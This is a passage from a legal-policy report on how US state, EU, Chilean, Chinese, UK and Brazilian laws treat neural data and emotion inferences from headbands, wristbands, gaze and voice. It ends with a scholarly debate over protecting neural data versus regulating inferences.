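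As Victory points out, even that right applies only when a company uses the data to infer characteristics about the consumer. Calculating a focus score surely involves such an inference, but turning muscle activity from a wristband into text arguably doesn't, because the software works out what someone wrote rather than what they are like. Meta could then treat the wristband's signal as ordinary personal information, even though it may contain a private message.

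Montana's law has the longest definition but may have the smallest effect. Legislators added neurotechnology data to a genetic privacy law whose duties fall on an "entity" that sells genetic tests to consumers or handles genetic data. A headband maker normally does neither. Victory suggests that legislators may have carried over the old definition of "entity" by accident, while the Neurorights Foundation presents the amendment as extending many genetic-privacy protections to neurotechnology data. A court might read "entity" broadly to avoid making the amendment almost pointless, but a headband maker has a good argument that the duties don't apply to it.

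Connecticut has the simplest definition of neural data, which is any information generated by measuring the activity of the central nervous system. This covers data from EEG headphones but probably not from wristbands. Connecticut requires consent, which is a stronger rule than California's opt-out. Accepting a product's general terms of use doesn't count as consent, which should make it harder for companies to bundle permission to collect EEG data into those terms.

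Delaware's law goes further by treating an inference as sensitive when a company uses it to "reveal or identify" something on the law's list, such as a health condition, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). An app that used gaze to detect a mental illness would therefore need consent, even though gaze may not be neural data. An app that only judged whether someone was bored probably wouldn't need it, since boredom isn't on the list.

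It is unclear whether Delaware's term covers data from the peripheral nervous system. Baker Donelson's *The Delaware Effect* (2026) describes neural data as "brain activity measurements", which would exclude data from wristbands, but that is the law firm's description, not the statute's wording.

In Delaware, a company that has consent to process sensitive data must also limit the processing to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose it disclosed. It can sell the data only if the sale is strictly necessary for something the customer asked for, and it must first give notice and get consent, then keep a record of that consent for five years. Selling EEG data to an advertiser seems very unlikely to be necessary for meditation, so for most neural data this rule comes close to a ban on sales.

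Customers in Delaware will also be able to see inferences a company has drawn about them and get a list of the third parties that received their data. The right to the list doesn't cover pseudonymous data, which might give companies a reason to store EEG under a code instead of a name, as Emotiv did with data from closed accounts.

### Small companies and anonymous data

Small companies can fall outside several of these laws. California's applies to businesses with revenue above about $26.6 million a year, and to smaller ones that trade in data on at least 100,000 people or households or earn at least half their revenue from selling data. A start-up that sells 20,000 headbands a year at $300 each and doesn't sell data would earn $6 million, too little for California's law to apply. It would also have too few customers for Colorado's, which normally applies only to companies with data on at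 least 100,000 residents, or 25,000 if they make money from selling data.

Connecticut's law would apply to the start-up if it did business there, because since July 2026 handling sensitive data has been enough to bring a company under the law, regardless of how many people the data concerns. For neural data, that is a lower threshold than Delaware's 10,000 consumers, which Delaware announced as the lowest in the nation. Baker Donelson puts 10,000 people at roughly 1% of Delaware's population, and few young headband companies will have data on that many residents.

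Delaware closes part of this gap by covering third parties that acquire personal data from a company subject to the law. According to McDermott's *Delaware joins the “fun,” amends state consumer privacy law* (2026), these third parties are covered regardless of how many people's data they handle, a rule unique to Delaware. A small analytics firm that bought EEG recordings from a large headset maker would therefore have to follow the law.

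Companies of any size can use another exemption, for de-identified data, which nobody can reasonably link to a person. State privacy laws generally don't apply to such data if the company publicly promises not to re-identify it and binds recipients to the same promise. Neurable's policy, which lets it share data after removing identifying details, resembles this arrangement.

It is doubtful that EEG without a name meets that standard. The answer may depend on the recipient, because only some recipients will hold earlier recordings of the same person. A company that wants to share data has an interest in assuming that the recipient holds none.

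### California's workplace law

Most of these laws protect people as consumers, so they leave out much of what happens at work. Colorado's and Connecticut's don't cover people acting as employees. Delaware's new rules do cover some employment decisions. If an employer refused someone a promotion because of focus scores sent by a headband company, the employer would have to tell the worker, describe the data it relied on, and normally offer a human review on request.

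California went further on September 30, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI-based surveillance tools to collect neural data or to infer an employee's emotional state. It uses the same definition of neural data as the consumer law, so it covers data from the peripheral nervous system. The ban on inferring emotions applies to any signal, including a voice on a customer service call.

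The May version of the bill would have banned inferences from gait, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *AB 1883* (2026), but the final text omits that ban. Employers can therefore still use AI to study how workers move in a headset, as long as they don't infer emotions or break another law.

The definition of a surveillance tool may also cover products bought for other purposes, because it includes any device that collects data on employees' actions by means other than direct observation. A warehouse that gave staff muscle-sensing wristbands to control their glasses would be collecting such data, probably with AI, and the signal may well count as neural data. Read literally, the law could forbid this collection even if no manager ever looked at the recordings.

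The biggest uncertainty is an exception for safety. The law "does not prohibit an employer from using a workplace surveillance tool to ensure safety". If that overrides the ban, a trucking company could keep using EEG caps to detect drowsy drivers. The same sentence also allows tools that fall outside the ban, so a worker could argue that it only confirms what is already legal. But that reading would make the mention of safety redundant, and courts usually avoid such readings. If the exception does override the ban, an employer might try to describe ordinary attention tracking as a safety measure.

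The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. The law mentions employees recovering a penalty but does not clearly give them a right to sue on their own. It has a narrow exemption for aircraft development and for defence, security and space work where federal rules or contracts make surveillance reasonably necessary. The law should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California bills signed this year.

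### The vetoed ban on selling sensitive data

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1542, which would have banned businesses from selling or sharing consumers' sensitive personal information. The bill exempted commercial credit reporting agencies, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). California already classifies neural data as sensitive, so the ban would have covered EEG recordings.

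The advertising industry objected that the bill would ban sales even when consumers agreed to them. In a letter to Newsom, *AB 1542* (2026), the Network Advertising Initiative asked for a veto, arguing that the wording was too broad. Newsom called the proposal a "categorical ban" and "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

The objection has some force, since people can have good reasons to share their data. But under California's existing law, a company that passes data to someone else at a consumer's direction isn't selling it. A person with an implant could therefore probably still have had the company send their recordings to researchers. The ban would mainly have affected data trading that companies initiate themselves.

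Consumer Reports (2026), which supported the bill, lists Connecticut, Maryland, Oregon and Virginia as states that already ban the sale of certain sensitive information. Of these, only Connecticut has a neural-data law. Delaware sets strict conditions on sales but does not ban them completely. In California, a company covered by the privacy law can sell a consumer's neural data until the consumer opts out, and people are unlikely to opt out if they don't know about the sale.

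California's SB 923 extends consumers' right to delete data collected directly from them to cover all data collected about them, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). That could include a recording that a company obtained from someone else.

### Biometric and health-data laws

Laws on biometric data are older than laws on neural data and mostly protect a person's identity. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, has led to the most lawsuits because it lets people sue companies themselves. Companies must publish a retention policy and get written permission before they collect a biometric identifier, and they can't sell one. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that people can sue over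 a violation without showing any further harm.

A 2024 amendment to Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method. A headset maker that negligently collected biometric identifiers from 50,000 people in Illinois could still owe $50 million, or $1,000 per person.

The listed identifiers are a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, and a scan of hand or face geometry. Illinois General Assembly's *HB2984* (2025) would add neural data, but the bill went back to the House Rules Committee in March 2025, a month and a half after its introduction. Head movement isn't on the list either, although there is much stronger evidence that it identifies people than that EEG does.

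In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court ruled that Apple didn't possess or collect fingerprint and face data that stayed on users' own devices under their control. The same reasoning would probably protect Apple in a case over the Vision Pro's iris scans, which only the headset's Secure Enclave can read. A company that copied iris scans to its servers would have a much weaker defense.

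A federal appeals court held in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers a numerical description of a face only if it can identify the person. Meta won because its "face signatures" of people who didn't use Facebook could not identify them. Under this test, the law might not cover an eye image that a headset uses only to find the pupil, since it might not identify anyone in practice, but it could cover a sharp image of the iris.

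In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a federal judge let a customer's claim proceed over a drive-through voice assistant that allegedly analysed features such as pitch to identify people. The judge decided only that the claim was plausible, but the ruling suggests that extracting the pitch features used to detect stress could be risky for a company if the same features can identify the speaker.

The Illinois law also exempts information captured from a patient in a health care setting. In 2023 a federal judge applied that exemption to a tool for trying on Dior sunglasses virtually. Sellers of smart glasses with corrective lenses might make the same argument about face scans used for fitting, though it would be harder to make about recordings from daily use.

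Texas has a similar list of identifiers but leaves enforcement to its Attorney General, who reached a $1.4 billion settlement with Meta over face recognition in 2024. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers information that identifies someone's physical or mental health, including what a company infers from nonhealth data. Its definition of biometric data includes gait patterns that contain identifying information. Companies need consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service requires, and consumers can sue. Although the act doesn't name neural data, it may protect headset wearers better than some laws that do.

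### Six signals under the laws

The table shows how six laws apply to six signals if the company is large enough to be covered and uses the signal for a product feature or a score, without trying to recognise the wearer. The first five columns cover neural-data laws, including Delaware's rule on inferences, and the last covers Illinois's biometric law.

| Signal | California | Colorado | Connecticut | Montana | Delaware, from 2027 | Illinois |
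|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditation headband (EEG) | Yes | Doubtful, likely no | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| sEMG wristband | Doubtful, likely yes | Doubtful, likely no | Doubtful, likely no | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Pupil size | Doubtful, likely no | No | Doubtful, likely no | No | Only if it reveals a listed trait | Doubtful, likely no |
| Gaze | Doubtful, likely no | No | No | No | Only if it reveals a listed trait | Doubtful, likely no |
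| Head movement | Doubtful, likely no | No | No | No | Only if it reveals a listed trait | No |
| Stressed voice | No | No | No | No | Only if it reveals a listed trait | Doubtful |

The wristband is the hardest device to classify. Muscles aren't part of the nervous system, but their voltages follow nerve signals so closely that California's definition probably covers recordings of them. In Montana, the company could also cite the exclusion of "motor activity". Connecticut's law covers only the brain and spinal cord. The nerve cells that control the hand begin in the spinal cord, but a court would probably treat a wrist sensor as measuring the peripheral nervous system.

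Whether pupil size counts as neural data depends on how the word "measuring" is read. Pupil size is evidence of nervous-system activity, but a camera measures the eye, not the nerves. Montana explicitly excludes pupil dilation. California does not mention pupils, but its exclusion of inferences from nonneural information suggests that they are excluded too. The same reasoning applies to gaze and head movement. Victory notes that under some definitions even the movement of a computer mouse might technically count as neural data, which few legislators are likely to have intended.

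Several answers in the table change if the company tries to recognise the wearer. Colorado's law is otherwise the narrowest listed, but its definition of biological data is broad enough to cover all six signals when the purpose is identification. California separately protects biometric information used to identify people, including gait and any voice recordings from which a company could extract a voiceprint. A VR company that built movement signatures to catch banned players would probably be covered. A company that only stored players' movements for a leaderboard probably would not be, although someone else could use those recordings to identify the players.

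Rules on health data fill some of the remaining gaps. If a company used head movement to detect Parkinson's disease, most state privacy laws would treat the result as sensitive because it concerned a diagnosis. It is less clear whether they would treat an inference about stress the same way, since stress can be a symptom or an ordinary response to a deadline. Once AB 1883 takes effect, a call centre in California won't be able to use AI to infer an agent's emotional state from their voice, unless an exception applies. The state's neural-data law would still not require a game company to get its players' consent before doing the same to them.

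## Law and standards outside the United States

The European Union's general privacy law, the GDPR, applies to any company that sells headsets or headbands there, whatever its size and wherever it is based. It protects employees as well as consumers. It doesn't mention neural data, so how strongly it protects a recording depends on which of its existing categories the recording falls into.

### When the GDPR treats a signal as sensitive

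Personal data is any information about an identifiable person. EEG, gaze, voice and head movement data qualify when a company stores them under a customer's account. The company then needs a legal basis, such as consent, for using the data. It may collect only what its stated purpose requires, and it must generally let the customer see and delete the data.

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's highest court ruled that coded data can fall outside the definition of personal data when the recipient has no realistic way to identify the people in it. EEG data without the customer's name may therefore still be personal data if the recipient holds earlier recordings of the same wearers, which may also matter under the US exemption for de-identified data.

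The GDPR also prohibits the use of certain "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. For a consumer company, the exception is normally explicit consent. Health data and biometric data are both special categories, but the tests for whether data qualifies as one or the other differ.

Whether data counts as health data depends on what it reveals. An EEG recording that a company screens for epilepsy clearly qualifies. Raw EEG that contains signs of epilepsy might qualify even if nobody screens it, because the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that the GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not a company is looking for such data. That case concerned visits to websites and apps, so its effect on raw sensor data is uncertain.

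The GDPR defines biometric data as the result of technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. Data that meets this definition gets special protection only if the company uses it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. Without that limit, ordinary photographs and video calls might need explicit consent, since they also record people's bodies. The GDPR's preamble makes this point about photographs.

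The table applies both tests to recordings stored under a customer's account.

| Use of the recording | Health data | Specially protected biometric data |
|---|---|---|
| EEG turned into a focus score | Doubtful | No |
| EEG screened for epilepsy | Yes | No |
| EEG or gaze used to log the wearer in | Probably not | Yes |
| Gaze used to select menu items | Probably not | No |
| Voice analysed for signs of depression | Yes | No |
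| Voice analysed for anger | Probably not | No |

Like Colorado's, the EU's strict rules don't apply to recordings that merely could identify customers. But in the EU, the ordinary rules still cover them.

National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People can also sue for compensation. In 2022 Hungary's authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €670,000) for using software to judge emotions from recorded customer calls, and ordered it to stop. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data. A company can therefore break the GDPR by inferring emotions even if neither special category applies.

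The GDPR's definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that information should not count as personal for a company that can't itself identify the person. National governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They would keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes (Lexie White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. For EEG, the choice of definition may make little practical difference, because under the 2025 ruling, whether data is personal already depends partly on who receives it.

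### The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites the limited reliability of such systems, which is consistent with the weak results from research glasses described earlier. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that workers and students cannot easily refuse.

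The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Happiness, anger and embarrassment count as emotions under the Act, but pain and fatigue do not. The definition also excludes software that only detects a smile or a raised voice, unless it uses the smile or voice to infer an emotion.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban but don't bind courts. The table gives examples from the guidelines. Several of these examples also appear in CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*.

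| Use | Banned? |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger | Yes |
| An employer infers job applicants' emotions | Yes |
| A school infers pupils' interest and attention | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its customers' emotions | No |
| Exam software follows a student's gaze to detect cheating | No, since it doesn't infer emotions |
| A system detects tiredness in pilots | No |
| Software infers emotions from written text | No, since text isn't biometric data |

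On this reading, the EU would probably not have allowed the headband programme at the Chinese primary school described earlier.

The guidelines interpret the exceptions narrowly. Future of Privacy Forum explains that therapeutic uses count as medical only if the product is an approved medical device, and that general monitoring of stress or burnout does not count. An employer who gave staff Neurable's headphones to monitor burnout could not rely on the medical exception, but might argue that burnout, like fatigue, isn't an emotion. The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not theft or fraud, which makes it clearer than the one in California's new workplace law.

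The ban mentions emotions but not intentions, so software that predicts from a worker's face whether they are about to resign might be legal. The Dutch data protection authority, however, thinks the ban covers both.

The meaning of "biometric data" is also uncertain. The AI Act's definition, unlike the GDPR's, doesn't require that the data can identify anyone. But according to the Act's preamble, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. If courts import the GDPR's requirement, the ban could exclude signals that reveal arousal without identifying the wearer. Pupil width alone might be excluded, but EEG would probably meet either definition.

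National authorities enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Since July 2026, however, the Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for some systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Meta's systems could be among them, while a small headband maker would normally deal with a national authority. Future of Privacy Forum cites no penalty under the ban, and the Budapest Bank case it uses as an enforcement example falls under the GDPR.

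### What remains legal in games and advertising

The AI Act allows companies to infer emotions outside work and education. A horror game can detect a player's fear to time its next monster, and a shopping app can measure which products excite a headset's wearer. The Act classifies such systems as high-risk, so their makers must test and document them and allow for human oversight.

Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the amendment left the emotion ban in place. Orrick notes that systems already on the market by the new date will have to comply only if they are substantially modified afterwards. A game company that launches its emotion detector in time could therefore avoid the high-risk duties unless it later modifies the detector substantially. It must still tell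 players that the detector is running, because the amendment didn't postpone that duty.

The EU's AI Act also limits what companies can do with body data. It bans systems that use biometric data to sort people by race, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, so a game can't use gaze data to guess whether a player is gay. This ban doesn't cover sorting by age, gender or health. The Act also bans manipulative techniques, but only if they distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

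The Digital Services Act stops online platforms from using special-category data to profile people for targeted adverts. An inferred mood usually isn't special-category data, so an advertiser could still target people who seemed bored or excited if it had a legal basis under the GDPR.

### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv case

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that science and technology respect people's physical and mental integrity. Under the amendment, legislators must give special protection to brain activity and information derived from it.

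Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped propose the amendment, tested it on a consumer product, the Emotiv Insight headset, which he bought online and received in March 2022. He accepted the company's terms when he set up a cloud account and again when he installed the software. His free licence didn't let him export his recordings, which Emotiv kept in its cloud. Girardi complained that this exposed him to re-identification, hacking and unauthorised reuse, and that Emotiv kept brain data for research even after a customer closed an account.

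Emotiv replied that Girardi had given express consent and could withdraw it, and that the risks were hypothetical. It also argued that the research data was anonymous and was therefore statistical information outside Chile's data protection law.

On August 9, 2023, the Supreme Court of Chile (2023) reversed a lower court's decision and ruled unanimously for Girardi, finding violations of his constitutional rights to physical and mental integrity and to privacy. Chilean law requires specific, informed consent to scientific research on people, and the judges held that customers don't give it by accepting a device's terms. Anonymizing the data didn't remove the need for this consent. This reasoning would rule out much of the bundled consent described earlier, at least for research.

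The court also objected that Emotiv had sold the headset without a customs certificate or a full review by the authorities. This objection is less convincing, because the health authority had already told the courts that the device needed no authorisation.

The court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data immediately and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. It did not grant his requests to make Emotiv rewrite its privacy policy for all Chilean users and suspend sales until then. In Chile a ruling binds only the parties to the case, so other customers would have to bring their own complaints.

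The review that followed had little effect on data protection. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that the health authority concluded in 2024 that the Insight wasn't a medical device, because Emotiv didn't sell it for diagnosis or treatment. The device therefore fell outside the authority's normal powers. A bill with detailed rules on neurotechnology had passed the Senate but was still before the lower house in April 2026. Until such rules exist, it is unclear who supervises a focus score that a company derives from brain activity, even though the constitution's wording seems to cover it.

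It is also unclear how much the amendment affected the result. Stanford Law School cites commentators who think ordinary privacy law could have supported much of it, and the reasoning on research consent comes from an older statute. Chile's new general data protection law, which was due to take effect on December 1, 2026, may protect most users more than the amendment does because it creates an agency that can fine companies.

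### International recommendations

International bodies have published several texts on neural data in the past 13 months. None binds companies, and no regulator or court can penalise a government for ignoring them. The texts can still influence how governments write laws and how regulators interpret existing ones.

The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology has the broadest support. More than 190 countries adopted it in November 2025, according to the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026). It covers neural data and other data that can reveal mental states, which could include gaze and pupil size. Most US state definitions leave out gaze and pupil size.

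Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* describes the framework's provisions for consumer products. Under the framework, governments should prohibit the use of neural data to manipulate people through recommender systems, which choose what a user sees next, and restrict its use for "nudging". They should also ban marketing through neurotechnology while people sleep. Such marketing is plausible because sleep headbands already record their wearers all night, and some devices can play sounds. The ban on manipulation will be harder to apply, because a government would have to decide when a recommendation based on a focus score becomes manipulative.

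The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a paper on neurodata governance in October 2026. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* describes the paper's study of 16 companies in six countries. The companies distinguished physiological data from "inferred data", such as conclusions about someone's emotions. The OECD paper recommends that governments clarify how the law classifies neurodata and who is responsible for it, set common technical standards, build secure ways to share data, and cooperate internationally. The OECD analysts favour rules that vary with each product's purpose and risk.

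Jared Genser, who co-wrote the review of 30 companies' policies, told LaCasse that neural data and inferences from it should be treated as sensitive from the start. He also noted that the 16 companies reported contact with medical device regulators, but almost none with data protection authorities. This is a poor match for consumer products because a medical regulator may conclude that a headband is outside its jurisdiction, as the Insight case shows.

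The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, issued a statement on September 8, 2026. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* argues that protecting individuals' data is too narrow a goal and that governments should consider the whole system that collects and reuses brain data, including devices, cloud services, AI models and business practices.

This approach is reasonable because Brain2Qwerty became more accurate when its makers trained it on several people's recordings together, and because deleting one person's recordings, as Emotiv had to do, wouldn't necessarily change a model already trained on them. But the group's concept of "neuro-AI infrastructures" is so broad that it gives a regulator little idea of where to begin. The group accepts that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed and that rules should be proportionate to them.

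In a report to the General Assembly dated August 27, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warns that courts or police could obtain neural data from consumer devices, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). He recommends that countries ban compulsory brain-based lie detection and give neural data the highest level of legal protection.

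A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, is working on *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neuroscience and neurotechnologies* (2026). The guidelines wouldn't be binding either, but they may be more influential because the committee oversees Convention 108, a binding data protection treaty, and the guidelines could affect how member countries apply it.

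### China, the United Kingdom and Brazil

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives extra protection to information whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property. It names biometric and medical data as examples but leaves the list open, so brain recordings could qualify even if nobody uses them to identify the wearer. A company that relies on consent needs separate consent for such data, which makes it harder to bundle that consent with others.

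This law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive and requires companies to get a parent's consent to use it. A school headband programme like the one in Jindong District would now need parents' permission.

The Cyberspace Administration of China and other government departments enforce the law, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan under this and two other laws, partly for unlawfully collecting 107 million face-recognition records. The case didn't involve brain data. China also issued ethics guidelines for brain-computer interface research in February 2024, but they are advisory and aimed mainly at researchers rather than companies selling headbands.

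The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work. A UK employer who wants to infer stress from a headset must still comply with data protection law, including its limits on consent at work. In 2024 the data protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. The regulator plans to consult on guidance for neural data in early 2027, according to LaCasse.

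Brazil's data protection law treats biometric data as sensitive whenever it is linked to a person, whether or not the company intends to identify anyone. It therefore probably covers more headset data than the GDPR's special category does. A bill introduced in 2022 proposed adding a definition of neural data and rules to protect it. In January 2025, the national data protection authority ordered Tools for Humanity, which scans people's irises to verify that they are human, to stop paying Brazilians for the scans because the money could undermine their freedom to refuse.

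## Should the law protect neural data or restrict inferences?

Most neural-data laws protect a recording because of where it came from. Suppose a company sells stress scores to insurers. It calculates one customer's score from an EEG headband, another's from pupil size in a VR headset, and a third's from the sound of their voice on recorded calls. All three score 80 out of 100, and the insurer charges them all more. California's neural-data law would protect the headband customer but probably not the other two.

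Some scholars defend special protection for neural data. Others would extend it to any bodily data that could reveal a mental state, or regulate how companies use the inferences they draw, whatever signal they used.

### The case for protecting neural data

Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, proposed four new human rights: to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. In a passage quoted in *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law*, they argue that brain data relate "very directly to one's inner life and personhood" and that the information is hard to separate from its source. People can leave a thought out of a diary, but they have much less control over what electrodes record.

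*The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (Spichak, 2025) reports that the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste co-founded the Neurorights Foundation to campaign for such rights and helped write Chile's constitutional provision. In *Mental privacy*, Yuste and Łukasz Szoszkiewicz argue that neural data can expose involuntary activity that people don't recognise in themselves. They point out that freedom of thought is an absolute right in international law, and conclude that data from which others could infer thoughts should have the same protection.

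These arguments justify special protection for neural data from consumer headbands less clearly than they seem to. Pupil size is at least as involuntary as EEG, and people in an fMRI scanner deliberately defeated a language decoder by silently naming animals. Taken literally, the argument from freedom of thought would also protect pupil recordings and perhaps a person's search history. The best evidence that a device can detect unexpressed thoughts comes from brain implants, not headbands.

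Treating the voice differently is easier to justify, because people speak to be heard and listeners routinely notice strain in a voice. But noticing strain in conversation is different from scoring every call for it and selling the results.

Neural data is also hard to define. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste include any measurable signal that reflects neural activity, and they count muscle signals because muscle fibres faithfully follow the nerve cells that control them. The muscles of the iris also follow nerves, so pupil size could count too. A lawmaker could exclude it because pupils respond mostly to light, but would then have to decide how faithfully a signal must follow the nerves to qualify.

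One clear advantage of a neural-data rule is that it applies when a company collects a recording, before anyone knows what future software could find in it. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste appeal to the precautionary principle, under which governments act on credible evidence of serious harm without waiting for certainty. They suggest monitoring EEG devices after they go on sale, requiring human rights risk assessments, and temporarily banning the most controversial devices.

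A human right would also restrict governments, which consumer law mostly doesn't do. *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law* concludes that the current European framework doesn't prohibit every nonconsensual use of brain-reading in criminal justice.

### Widening the category to cognitive biometrics

Ienca later co-wrote a broader proposal, *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024). It defines cognitive biometric data as neural data plus other "biometric and biosensor data" that could "be processed and used to infer mental states", including thinking, emotions, and desires or intentions. Ienca and Farahany were among the experts who drafted UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology, and its first draft used a version of this definition.

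Magee and colleagues argue that lawmakers have borrowed scientific categories that don't match the interest they want to protect. Colorado's legislature, for example, justified its law by saying that neural data can reveal emotions and mental states. Eye tracking can reveal these too, but the law covers non-neural signals only when companies use them for identification. Magee and colleagues report that lobbying narrowed the bill in this way.

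Their definition would cover the headband and headset customers. It would probably cover the caller too, since voices have long been used as biometrics, although few people would call a microphone a biosensor. All three could then claim what Magee and colleagues call a "privacy floor": opt-in consent, security, limits on collection and use, and rights to see, correct and delete their data.

This floor would add little for companies that already comply with strict privacy laws. Magee and colleagues cite a survey of 23 privacy laws. Of these, 17 required both notice and opt-in consent for sensitive data, 22 limited collection and purpose, 22 gave people rights over their data, and all 23 required security. Magee and colleagues go further. They want companies, by default, to process raw data on or near the user's device or encrypt it end to end. They also want extra protection for data without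 names, which most privacy laws exempt.

The main objection is that the category could include nearly all behavioural data. Whether a signal "could" reveal a mental state depends on the available software, so the category would grow as new software appears. Victory describes the same difficulty with broad definitions of neural data. Typing depends on signals from the brain to the hands, but treating every keystroke as sensitive could be unworkable. Narrow definitions cover too little, because a company that infers emotion from heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech may learn as much as, or more than, one that measures the nervous system.

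Magee and colleagues reply that laws on identification already face similar ambiguities, and that regulators can issue guidance on borderline signals. This reply is only partly convincing, because a regulator can check whether a program identified the right person more reliably than whether it identified the right emotion. In the study of research glasses, head movement seemed to reveal emotions but may only have indicated which clip was playing. A regulator would have to decide whether that result makes the tracking data from every VR game sensitive.

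The proposal may still influence legislation. Farahany chairs a study committee on mental privacy at the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states, according to The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*. She is also helping write principles on biometrics for a joint project of the American and European law institutes, as The ALI Adviser reports.

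### Regulating uses and harms

The wider category still covers only data measured from the body. If the company inferred stress from the messages a fourth customer typed, neither neural-data laws nor the cognitive-biometrics definition would be likely to apply.

Daniel Solove, a privacy law scholar, thinks adding more kinds of data to a list can't close this gap. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), he calls protection for neural data necessary but "far from sufficient", because companies can learn so much about mental activity from other data. He also criticises definitions that leave out the peripheral nervous system. That criticism applies to Connecticut's law, but the definitions in California, Colorado and Montana include the peripheral nervous system.

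*The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) explains how inferences undermine two common legal tools, consent and lists of sensitive data. A privacy notice tells people what a company collects, so their consent doesn't extend to facts the company works out later. Lists of sensitive data fail because software can derive sensitive facts from ordinary ones. Solove's main example is the retailer Target, which reportedly identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins.

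Solove also cites research by Michal Kosinski and colleagues in which Facebook likes revealed people's political party with 85% accuracy and their race with 95%. Here, accuracy means how often a program ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other. That is easier than labelling each person correctly, but the likes still reveal a substantial amount about people.

Solove (2024) instead argues in *Data Is What Data Does* that legal protection should be proportionate to the harm and risk from collecting, using and transferring data. The table applies the three approaches to the stress company and some variations.

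| What the company does | Neural-data rule | Cognitive-biometrics rule | Rule based on harm and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells insurers a stress score from EEG | Applies | Applies | Strict |
| Sells insurers a stress score from pupil size | Usually doesn't apply | Applies | Strict |
| Sells insurers a stress score from voice | Doesn't apply | Probably applies | Strict |
| Sells insurers a stress score from typed messages | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply | Strict |
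| Uses an EEG stress score only to choose relaxing music | Applies | Applies | Light |
| Stores raw EEG without analysing it | Applies | Applies | Depends on the risk |

Solove's approach is the only one of the three that treats all the insurance customers alike and distinguishes a score that raises someone's premium from one that picks a song. But Solove's two positions are in some tension. If regulators learn nothing useful from the nature of data, it is unclear why neural data needs its own protection. One way to reconcile them is to treat neural-data laws as a stopgap while most privacy laws still rely on lists.

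Some people with a direct interest in neurotechnology also favour regulating uses or inferences rather than neural data as such. José Muñoz contributed to a brief supporting Guido Girardi against Emotiv in Chile, but argues in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) for rules based on use. Pintarelli and Oxley (2025), in *Beyond neural data*, call for protection from inferences across technologies. Oxley runs Synchron, which makes brain implants and would benefit if the law didn't single out brain data. His interest is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but not to reject it.

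### Inferences are hard to see from outside

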